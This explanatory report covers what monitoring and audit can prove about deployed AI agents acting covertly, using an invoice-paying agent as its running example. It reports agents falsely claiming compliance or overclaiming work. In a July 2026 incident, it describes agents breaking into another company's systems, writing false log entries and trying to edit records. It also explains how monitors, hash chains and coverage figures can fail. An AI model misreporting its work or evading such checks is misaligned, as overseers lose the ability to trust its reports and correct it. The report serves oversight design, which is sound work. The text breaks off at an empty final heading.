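# What monitoring and audit can and cannot show about whether a deployed AI agent is acting covertly

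## What does it mean for a deployed agent to act covertly, and what do monitoring and audit do about it?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or calling other software. Companies and public bodies now deploy agents to do real work, often for long stretches without a person approving each step. The organisation that deploys an agent, called its operator, decides what the agent may do. An action outside those limits is unsanctioned, and it is covert if the agent also conceals or misreports it. Monitoring and audit are ways of finding out whether an agent has taken either kind of action.

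Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* compares an advanced agent to an employee who receives a high-level goal, works with little oversight and reports back only occasionally. Someone who delegates work to such an agent may know little about what it is doing. The Australian Government requires its agencies to monitor their agents continuously, and suggests that they check, among other things, whether each agent acts only within its permitted scope.

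### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives an agent three tools: the mailbox where suppliers' invoices arrive, the accounting program and the bank's payment interface. Each day the agent reads the new invoices, enters them in the accounts and orders the payments, and in the evening it sends the finance manager a short report. The agent may pay any invoice that matches an order, up to €10,000, but the finance manager must approve larger payments first. These limits exist only in the company's written procedure, so the bank's software will carry out a €14,000 transfer whether or not the manager has approved it.

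One day the agent pays a €900 repair bill and books it under furniture stock. The booking is a mistake within the agent's authority, since the company allowed it to pay and book the bill.

A week later, while the finance manager is on leave, a timber supplier sends an invoice for €14,000 and threatens to halt deliveries. The agent orders the payment and writes in that evening's report that it paid without approval because the invoice was due. The payment was unsanctioned but open. It would have been covert if the agent had written that the manager approved it, or had left it out of the report.

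The transfer order looks the same in every version of the timber story, including one in which the manager did approve. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses test tasks that each come in two versions, which differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. That fact decides whether the agent may take the critical action. The paper also compares the agents' reports with the test environment's own log, and separates candid reports from those that omitted or misrepresented the violation. Establishing that an action was covert requires comparing the action with the agent's authority to take it, and the agent's report with the action.

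Some actual reports are harder to classify. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a workplace rule, such as the rule that payments need a second signature. An AI judge classified the final reports that followed 178 violations. Across all the models, 60 reports falsely claimed compliance; 2 left the violation out; 67 disclosed it, some with a justification; and 49 described the action without calling it a violation. In the wholesaler's case, a report of that last kind would include the line "paid timber supplier, €14,000", which is true but leaves out the missing approval. Whether to call this covert is partly a matter of choice. A manager who checks the listed payments against her approvals will find the violation, but that check would not reveal a payment missing from the list.

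Those counts show what forms a report can take, but they are weak evidence of how often agents in real use mislead their operators, because the sample has at most 20 violations per model and the tasks offered no permitted way to finish. Ignorance of the rules does not explain the violations. Among agents told to keep going until the job was done, 98.3% of violations of rules in internal documents occurred after the agent had seen the text of the rule.

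An action can be unsanctioned whatever the agent's motive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's programming agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and does more than the user would approve, it misjudges what the action will affect, someone has planted instructions in a text it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. Any of these can lead an agent to exceed its authority. If the invoice agent had misread its limit as €100,000, the timber payment would still be unsanctioned.

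Definitions of covertness differ on whether it requires intent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with the testing group Apollo Research, defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", so an investigator using this definition must show that the agent acted deliberately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether an agent's final message claimed work that the transcript shows it did not do, regardless of intent. The transcript is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one session. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files. Nobody told the agents to lie, and they had no forbidden act to cover up. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80.4% of those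 incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

Some false reports are even more mundane. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly created four new to-do files, then reported 14 pending items when the directory held ten. An investigator can establish such a misreport from records, but it is weak evidence of intent. For monitoring and audit, it is therefore more useful to call an agent's action "covert" in the sense that can be checked, which is that the agent acted outside its authority and its account conceals or misstates this.

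### Records and their readers

The evening report cannot settle the finance manager's doubt, so she needs records that do not depend on it and a person or an automated system to read them. Four terms describe most of the available options.

| Means | When it works | What it produces | For the timber payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | As events happen | A computer system's time-ordered entries | "€14,000 to timber supplier, 16:02" |
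| Audit trail | Accumulates as events happen, for later use | A set of logs that lets a later reader reconstruct who did what, when and with whose authority | The transfer, the invoice, the agent's identity and the empty approval field |
| Monitor | Before an action runs, or some time after | A flag on activity that looks unsanctioned, and sometimes a block | "Payment above limit, no approval found" |
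| Audit | Afterwards, over a bounded period and scope | A stated conclusion about records and controls | "One payment above €10,000 in March lacked approval" |

An audit trail requires more than a collection of logs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asks that logs be structured, retained and tied to decisions about identity and approval, and notes that many organisations cannot reliably trace an agent's action back to a responsible person. At the wholesaler, an entry that names only "payments account" would prove that a transfer took place, but not whether the agent or a clerk had ordered it. If a log is also tamper-evident, later changes to its entries leave detectable traces.

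A monitor may be a fixed rule in a program, a person or another AI model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) prints the instructions for an AI monitor, which reads the user's task and the transcript so far, then decides whether the agent did anything that went beyond the request or against the user's wishes, such as transferring money without being asked. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

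Four measures describe how well a monitor works. Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that reaches the monitor. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of unsanctioned actions reaching the monitor that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Detection delay is the time from an action until someone able to respond knows of it.

### Five causes of not knowing

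An agent's actions can go unseen even when it hides nothing. Suppose the agent made the timber payment openly in March, and the finance manager still does not know about it in June. This could have five causes, and money spent on fixing the wrong one is wasted.

An agent's action may go unrecorded, for example because an employee ran the agent from a personal account that the company does not log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes similar complaints from practitioners, who did not know which systems staff were using on their own devices and struggled to log activity across scattered infrastructure. The remedy is to record more, preferably in the tools the agent uses, so that the record does not depend on the agent. A more capable monitor would not help, because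 it cannot check actions that were never recorded.

In other cases, the record exists but nobody has read it. When instructed to finish the job, the agents that Lee and colleagues tested made a median of 41 tool calls per task and left a transcript of 169 kilobytes, roughly ninety printed pages. Asking a person to approve each step does not guarantee attention either. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of its agent's permission requests, and reports that people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. The usual way to extend coverage is to have software read everything and pass a small part on to people.

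A reader can also look straight at the action and fail to recognise it. A clerk who scans the bank log sees a familiar supplier and a plausible sum, but can't tell that the payment was never approved, because approvals are recorded in another file. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in most of the misses its engineers examined, its own monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The reader therefore needs to see what the agent was authorised to do alongside the record of what it did, and sometimes needs better judgement as well. Chan points out that harmful behaviour may become recognisable only long after it occurs, which is a reason to keep logs that have already been reviewed.

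Sometimes a monitor flags the payment but nobody acts, because the alert goes to a shared mailbox that nobody is responsible for checking. One participant in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report found it unclear what the plan was after someone had detected an anomaly. Alerts need a procedure that names a person to respond, sets a deadline and gives that person the power to suspend the agent's access to the bank. The detection delay continues until that person learns of the payment, even if the monitor flagged it promptly.

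The last possibility is that someone other than the operator holds the decisive record. The wholesaler's log contains the payment order, but the bank knows which account received the money, and the supplier knows whether the invoice was genuine. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that developers, hosts and providers of AI systems each hold only partial information. The problem grows when an agent enters systems it isn't authorized to use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, in 2026. When records are split this way, the operator needs either an agreement that others will share theirs or an outside party with access to several sets of records. Privacy law limits both options, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent.

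### Before the action or after it

A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. Anthropic built one into Claude Code, its programming agent. Reading files and editing within the project need no check, but commands that could do more harm go first to a separate AI model. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a wrong decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the session stops and the matter is referred to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that this check would replace permission prompts as the default on several of the company's plans.

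Every false alarm from a blocking monitor interrupts legitimate work, which puts pressure on its designers to let doubtful cases through. Anthropic reports that a fast first filter, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager ones. When a slower second check reviewed the actions the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

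After-the-fact monitoring reviews an action that has already run. It cannot recover the €14,000, but it can cover the whole session, including the results of each action and the agent's final report. This matters especially for covert action, because the agent has not yet written the evening report when it orders the timber payment. A blocking monitor can flag the payment as unsanctioned, but it has no report to check for concealment. The concealment usually becomes visible only when someone later compares the report with the log.

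How much to block then depends largely on what the operator can undo. The wholesaler can easily correct a wrong booking in June, so a nightly review is enough, but a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse within hours. Chan suggests holding payments above a set amount for the user to review, and says real-time monitoring works best where somebody can assess a flag quickly.

### Guarantees and evidence

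A guarantee rules out an outcome under stated assumptions. Suppose the bank agrees to refuse any transfer above €10,000 until the finance manager confirms it on her own phone. The agent then cannot make such a payment without her confirmation, provided that the bank's check works and nobody else can use the phone. To rule out payments she has not really considered, the company must also assume that she reads what she confirms, and the evidence on approval fatigue makes this the weakest of these assumptions. The guarantee covers only transfers above €10,000, so a €9,000 payment to the wrong supplier would still go through.

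If a monitor that misses 17% of overeager actions doesn't flag a payment, that is a reason to worry less about the payment, but it doesn't rule out a problem. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases inside one company, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, and there is no basis for applying it to an agent that pays invoices. Concealment weakens the evidence further. OpenAI gives the example of a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks so well that, from outside, he looks as lawful as an honest colleague and more successful.

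An audit also mostly produces evidence, but it adds assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim from someone who has examined the evidence for it. An accountant who compares every transfer in the bank's March records with the manager's approvals can give the wholesaler strong assurance about whether any unapproved payments left that account that month. She can't give assurance about what the agent did in the mailbox, because she hasn't examined any evidence about it.

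## What can a log of an agent's actions prove?

In June the finance manager opens the wholesaler's records to find out how €14,000 left the account in March. How much she can prove depends on what each entry contains, who wrote it and whether anyone could have changed it since.

### What each entry should contain

A usable audit trail lets her ask the same questions about every action the agent took. For the timber payment, a full set of fields would look like this:

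| Field | Timber payment | Why she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Invoice agent 3.2, its model, and the payment rules in force that day | An update can change what the agent does or what it may do |
| Instruction | "Process today's invoices", plus the supplier's email | It separates the company's request from text the agent read elsewhere |
| Tool call | Bank transfer, €14,000, supplier's account number | She can compare the payment with the limit and the invoice |
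| Result | Bank accepted the order, reference 7731 | An attempted payment may have failed |
| Credential used | The agent's own bank login | It separates the agent from a clerk |
| Approver | None | The €10,000 rule turns on this field |
| Time | 16:02:15 | An approval counts only if it came before the payment |

The approver field is the easiest to get wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the service that issues permissions had not issued one for that email. The confirmation proves only that the window registered a click under somebody's account. The wholesaler's approver field should therefore point to an entry in a separate approval system. That entry should name the payee and the amount, because an approval of "a payment"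 could cover any payment.

The bank's reference number matters because it lets a reader match entries across systems. The agent's entry for another email in the same case has no such shared number, and the company lost an hour of its permission records while moving to new storage, so nobody can tell whether a permission existed. Zhao classes that email as undecidable because missing records don't prove that the agent broke a rule.

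### Who writes the record

The program that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log. It passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, so it can record information that no other system has, such as the instruction, the files the agent read and the reasoning before a payment.

It is also the record that an outsider has least reason to trust. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program itself. Three kept a log that the program could only add to, and the other thirteen lacked even that. An AI model judged the frameworks by reading their source code, and another company's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

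Such a log can be wrong without anyone meaning to mislead. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one command per turn. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had logged the traffic separately, outside the program. Of 365 unaltered records, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

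The systems that an agent uses keep narrower records. The bank has the amount, payee, time and login, but it has no copy of the agent's instruction and doesn't know whether the manager approved the payment. An identity service, which checks logins and issues permissions, can show who granted which permissions and when. Network equipment can show which outside addresses the agent's computer contacted, but usually not what it sent, because most traffic is encrypted.

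These records are valuable because the agent does not write them, but they are independent only if the agent's access rights don't let it change them. If the wholesaler gives its agent administrator rights over the accounting program, the agent may be able to change that program's log too, and the company would then lack the second, independent record it thought it had.

### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length called a hash. Changing one character of the text changes the hash. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, numbers its entries and computes each hash from the previous hash and the entry's number and contents.

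In a toy version, the chain starts from zero, and each new hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by seven, adding the payment in euros and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900, repair bill | 7 × 0 + 900 = 900 | 900 |
| 2 | €14,000, timber | 7 × 900 + 14,000 = 20,300 | 300 |
| 3 | €2,350, packaging | 7 × 300 + 2,350 = 4,450 | 450 |

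Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to €9,500, an amount that needs no approval. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 800, but the log contains 300, so she knows the entry has changed. If the person who changed it also replaces the 300 with 800, the hash of entry 3 should now be 950, but the log contains 450. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry. Someone who can rewrite every entry from the second onwards can produce a consistent chain that ends in 950.

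Deleting entry 3 takes less work. The two remaining entries still fit together, the chain ends in 300, and nothing in it shows that there was a third payment.

The defence against both is to give the latest hash to somebody else. If the wholesaler sends its accountant the number 450 that evening, neither a chain ending in 950 nor one ending in 300 will match it. *aiAuthZ* provides the latest hash for this purpose, and warns that only an outside copy can expose a rewrite of the whole log. This protects only the entries up to the last hash sent, so if the company sends one every evening, somebody could still cut off today's entries this afternoon.

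Under the toy rule, changing entry 2 to €9,000 also gives 300, so the auditor would not notice the change. Real systems must avoid this flaw. SHA-256, the function that *aiAuthZ* uses, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same result.

An intruder or an agent could also take over the computer that writes the log. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a defence in 1999. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, uses that key to calculate the next one, then destroys the old key. The calculation can't be reversed, so an attacker who seizes the computer gets only the current key and can forge later entries but not earlier ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of whole agent sessions, builds on this line of work.

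### Merkle trees

To check one entry out of millions in a hash chain, an auditor must work through every later entry to connect the one she is checking to the lodged hash. She may have no right to see many of those later entries.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the auditor needs only a few of them. For a log of four payments, the company hashes each payment, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It hashes those two results into a single number, the root, and deposits the root with an outsider. To prove that payment 2 was in the log, the company gives the auditor payment 2, the hash of payment 1 and the joint hash of payments 3 and 4, but not the other three payments themselves. She hashes payment 2, combines the result with the other two hashes in turn and checks whether the outcome matches the deposited root.

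Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof. Crosby and Wallach published efficient methods of this kind in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logging agents' actions at the level of the operating system, these methods needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. They can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. The company supplies enough hashes for the auditor to rebuild both logs' roots, and if the rebuilt roots match the originals, everything in yesterday's log is still there, unchanged.

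Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees across the internet to record certificates, the electronic documents browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Certificate issuers submit them to public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. The specification RFC 9162 defines the second version of the system.

That last step has no ready equivalent for agents. A website owner knows which certificates she requested, so she can recognise a false one. A company's agent log is normally private, so outsiders who could recognise a false entry don't see it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another design for agent records, points out that everyone else must still trust a company that runs its own sealed log. Lodging the log's roots with an outside party reduces how much they must trust the company, but only for entries already in the log.

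### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log can have integrity (its entries are unchanged since they were written), completeness (no entries are missing) and truth (its entries match what happened). Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only integrity. If the agent sends €14,000 but its software records €9,500, the hash chain preserves the wrong figure and every later integrity check will pass. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and outside copies for agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

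Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and then made the software keep false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Zhao proves the point about missing entries in general form. Suppose the agent made three payments in March and the manager approved them all. Now suppose it also made a fourth without approval and kept that payment out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. If the verdict is that the manager approved every payment, it is wrong in the second case. Signatures and lodged hashes don't solve this, because they cover only the entries that the agent's side submitted.

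To test whether careful readers would notice a change, Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and twenty people to spot the altered copies. The model that discriminated best flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each copy, and by majority they flagged 37% of the altered ones and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words.

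An independent second record did far better. The researchers logged the traffic to and from the model outside the agent's software and used a program to compare the two records item by item. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered records. The test used coding tasks in an environment the researchers controlled, where every message to the model had to pass through the point where they logged traffic. Few companies will be able to record everything an agent does in this way.

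The wholesaler can still do a simpler check, comparing the log with its bank statement, and should do it in both directions. Checking that each logged payment appears on the statement tests whether the log's entries are true, because if a payment is missing, either the entry is false or the payment failed. Checking that each payment on the statement appears in the log tests whether the log is complete. In Zhao's email case, the mail server shows four messages but the agent's signed log contains three. The fourth might have come from a person using the same account, which is a good reason to give an agent its own login.

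This comparison can disprove a claim much more easily than it can support one. If the statement shows a €14,000 transfer that has no match in a complete approvals record, then the claim that the manager approved every large payment the agent made is false. To support the claim, the finance manager would have to match every large payment to an approval and show that the agent could pay only through that bank. Each additional record covers another kind of action, but the records can't reveal an action that left no trace in any of them.

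### The false entries of July 2026

The best evidence on false log entries outside the laboratory comes from OpenAI's agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, contain tool-call entries that do not match what ran. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a harmless command appears next to a result it could not have produced.

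OpenAI picked most of these transcripts by searching for agents that used an unsanctioned message board, so the sample consists largely of agents that were already misbehaving, and the 7% is not a rate for agents in general. The true share within the sample is probably higher, because the investigators relied on AI models to search the transcripts and found that the search had missed several cases. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

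The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out because a successful enough attempt might leave no sign in the transcript. They consider it unlikely, since they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill, between crude tests and perfect concealment. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker because the search missed some of the crude cases.

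These entries were already false when the system recorded them, so a hash chain over the transcripts would not have flagged them. Some agents also tried to edit or delete older entries, which would have been an attack on integrity, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which this worked during the days they studied. A separate mechanism recorded the transcripts, which did not come from the log files the agents could reach.

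OpenAI's own technical report on the incident is more reassuring. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its monitors and graders (programs or models that score an agent's work) ultimately receive.

Neither account describes a successful change to older log entries, and both conclude that the agents wanted to mislead automated scoring and showed little interest in deceiving people. They are harder to reconcile on new entries that were false from the start. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, while OpenAI says that the logs its graders and monitors see were unaffected.

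Both statements can be true if graders and monitors read a record made at a different point from those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries. OpenAI does not say in that sentence which log it means. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking how an agent reached its answer would have read transcripts like the ones they received. If so, the statements conflict, at least for that kind of grader, although no such grader was running in these tests.

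At least 96 transcripts contain false entries, so OpenAI's sentence cannot support the broader claim that all its records of the incident are accurate. Whether false entries reached a monitor is still unknown. OpenAI could find out by identifying the log that its monitors read and comparing it with those 96 transcripts. The outside investigators could not do this because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit.

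### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period.

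None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that fall under EU safety law. An agent that screens job applicants would probably have to comply, but the wholesaler's invoice agent probably would not.

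Where Article 12's recording duty does apply, the resulting logs may prove less than a buyer would hope. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. That wording does not prevent a company from relying on a log written entirely by the agent's own software.

Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are unfinished. In 2025, experts at the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after deployment. Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

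The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, also has a working draft on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. It calls for tamper-evident audit records whose minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could record the timber payment as "bank transfer", with no payee. The draft creates no legal duty and may still change.

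### What full logs cost in privacy

A complete log of the invoice agent's actions would copy much of the wholesaler's mailbox. It would contain suppliers' bank details and prices, the names of their staff, and perhaps a message about the finance manager's absence through illness. The wholesaler would then have a second store of sensitive information to protect, and auditors and technicians would have reasons to open it.

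Removing names from logs only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that the times and details of an agent's actions can help an outsider work out whose agent it was. They also report that AI companies may have promised business customers confidentiality, which can prevent the companies from sharing logs even where data protection law would allow it.

A company can reduce the exposure by logging a document's hash in place of the document. If the supplier later produces its invoice, the auditor can hash that copy and check whether it matches the one the agent received. For short, predictable items such as payment amounts, the company should add a secret random value before hashing, because otherwise someone who holds the hash can try every likely amount until one matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries by default and lets a company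 reveal them one at a time.

*aiAuthZ* goes further and erases the encrypted contents after a set period. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover fingerprints of the contents, which remain. If the wholesaler had erased the contents of its March entries in May, the finance manager could still prove in June that the agent made a payment without approval and that nobody had altered the entry. But she could no longer read the supplier's email to tell whether the agent had misread the invoice or given in to the threat about deliveries.

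Zhao advises companies to limit second records to the fields a planned check requires, and to restrict who can read them and for how long. This works well for questions the company can foresee, such as whether each large payment had an approval. An investigator who later has a different question may need text that the company chose not to keep.

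## How likely is monitoring to catch an unsanctioned action, and how soon?

The log entry for the timber payment had no effect until someone at the wholesaler read it and acted on it in June. Suppose the company had instead paid a monitoring service to watch its invoice agent and agents at thousands of other firms. The service handles far too many sessions for people to read, so software screens nearly all of them and passes a few to staff.

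### From the payment to the response

The service must first record the session. A quick automatic filter scans the record and flags anything odd. A slower, more careful monitor model then reads the flagged session and either drops it or passes it to a member of staff. If she thinks the payment lacked approval, she escalates it to the wholesaler, where someone suspends the agent's access to the bank. Companies arrange these steps differently, and some have a capable model read every session from the start.

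The payment reaches the wholesaler's attention only if every step lets it through, so the chance of detection is a product:

P(detected) = P(captured) × P(flagged, if captured) × P(kept, if flagged) × P(escalated, if kept)

With invented rates, 1,000 unsanctioned payments would fare like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Payments left |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.999 | 999 |
| Automatic filter flags it | 0.90 | 899 |
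| Monitor model keeps it | 0.80 | 719 |
| Reviewer escalates it | 0.90 | 647 |

The service detects about 65% of the payments, although no step looks bad by itself. Perfect capture would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the monitor model's rate from 80% to 90% would increase overall detection to 73%.

When detection rates are multiplied, each rate has to be measured on the cases that the previous step flagged. Suppose tests show that the filter and the monitor model each recognise 90% of all unsanctioned payments. The share that both recognise could be anywhere from 80%, if they miss entirely different payments, to 90%, if they miss the same ones, so the 81% from multiplying the two rates may be wrong. The service can find the actual share by testing the model on the unsanctioned payments that the filter flagged, or by sending test cases through the whole pipeline.

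Companies usually measure coverage as the share of all activity they monitor, but the chance of detection depends on the share of unsanctioned actions they monitor. If the service handles ten million sessions, missing 0.1% of them leaves 10,000 unmonitored. Those sessions may belong to firms with unusual software and loose controls. If half of all unsanctioned payments happen in them, the service captures only the other half, and the chance of detection falls to about 32%.

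One fault can also disable several steps at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a fault in a misuse filter, which is a different tool from an agent monitor. One setting switched off both the filter's blocking and the record of what it had flagged, so reviewers received nothing. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later had a model read every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

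### Why most alarms are false

Unsanctioned actions are probably rare, so most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose ten of the service's ten million sessions contain an unsanctioned action. The automatic filter flags 90% of these sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, and a reviewer who opens an alarm at random has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding an unsanctioned action.

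Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, works through the same calculation for a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The rule behind both examples is:

P(bad, if flagged) = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

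Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of sessions that are bad; d is the detection rate; and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is one in a million, f decides nearly everything:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.00081% | 81 | 9 | 1 in 10 |

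For one alarm in ten to be true, the filter can flag only about eight of every million harmless sessions. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because finding all ten bad sessions instead of nine adds only one true alarm. Axelsson likewise concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of systems that detect intruders in computer networks, and that a low enough rate may be unattainable.

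Later steps in the pipeline exist largely to reduce the number of false alarms. If the monitor model keeps 80% of the bad sessions and drops 99% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 7 true alarms and 100 false ones, which a small team can read. But the model also discards nearly two of the nine bad sessions that the filter had found. Each extra filter leaves reviewers with less to read but can also remove real cases.

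The wholesaler can avoid most of this difficulty for the timber payment by using a fixed rule that checks every transfer above €10,000 against the approval records. The rule will raise few false alarms if those records are good. Monitor models are for actions that nobody foresaw well enough to write such a rule.

Anthropic ran a search of this sort in 2026, after discovering that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic deliberately made the first scan broad, which is reasonable when a model does the second review but would be impractical if people had to do it. Finding all four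 known incidents is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In March 2026, OpenAI described its routine monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most capable models, and it received the whole session, including the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI said the monitoring covered 99.9% of this traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

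IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitoring system processed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The company said it sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes.

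Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that these alerts amount to between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would have been near the level needed in the base-rate calculation. OpenAI's reviewers had fewer than 50 cases a week, a workload people can handle carefully. However, these figures don't show how many unsanctioned actions the monitor missed, since a monitor that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms.

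Anthropic's system works on a larger scale. Its monitor flags one or two of every thousand transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Automated filters and AI-written summaries then reduce the flagged transcripts to about 50 a week, or one in 2,000, for people to review.

Most of the other 1,999 flagged cases are probably harmless. But if the filters chose at random, a real case that the monitor had flagged would have a 0.05% chance of reaching a reviewer. The actual chance depends on how much better than random the filters are. The stages that discard the most cases have the least published testing. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future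 work.

Coverage figures need dates and stated limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August 2026, announced that after-the-fact monitoring had expanded to cover most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so it must have left out a good deal of activity before then. OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to coding traffic, and by November the company said it covered "most" deployment settings for its frontier models.

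A company can also be wrong about its own coverage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week examination of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring by a METR employee. One flaw the employee found could cause the system to misclassify agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to reach the monitor. METR thought the flaw was very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A coverage figure that relied on the same classification could have looked good even if the monitor was missing this traffic.

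### Why outsiders cannot judge these pipelines

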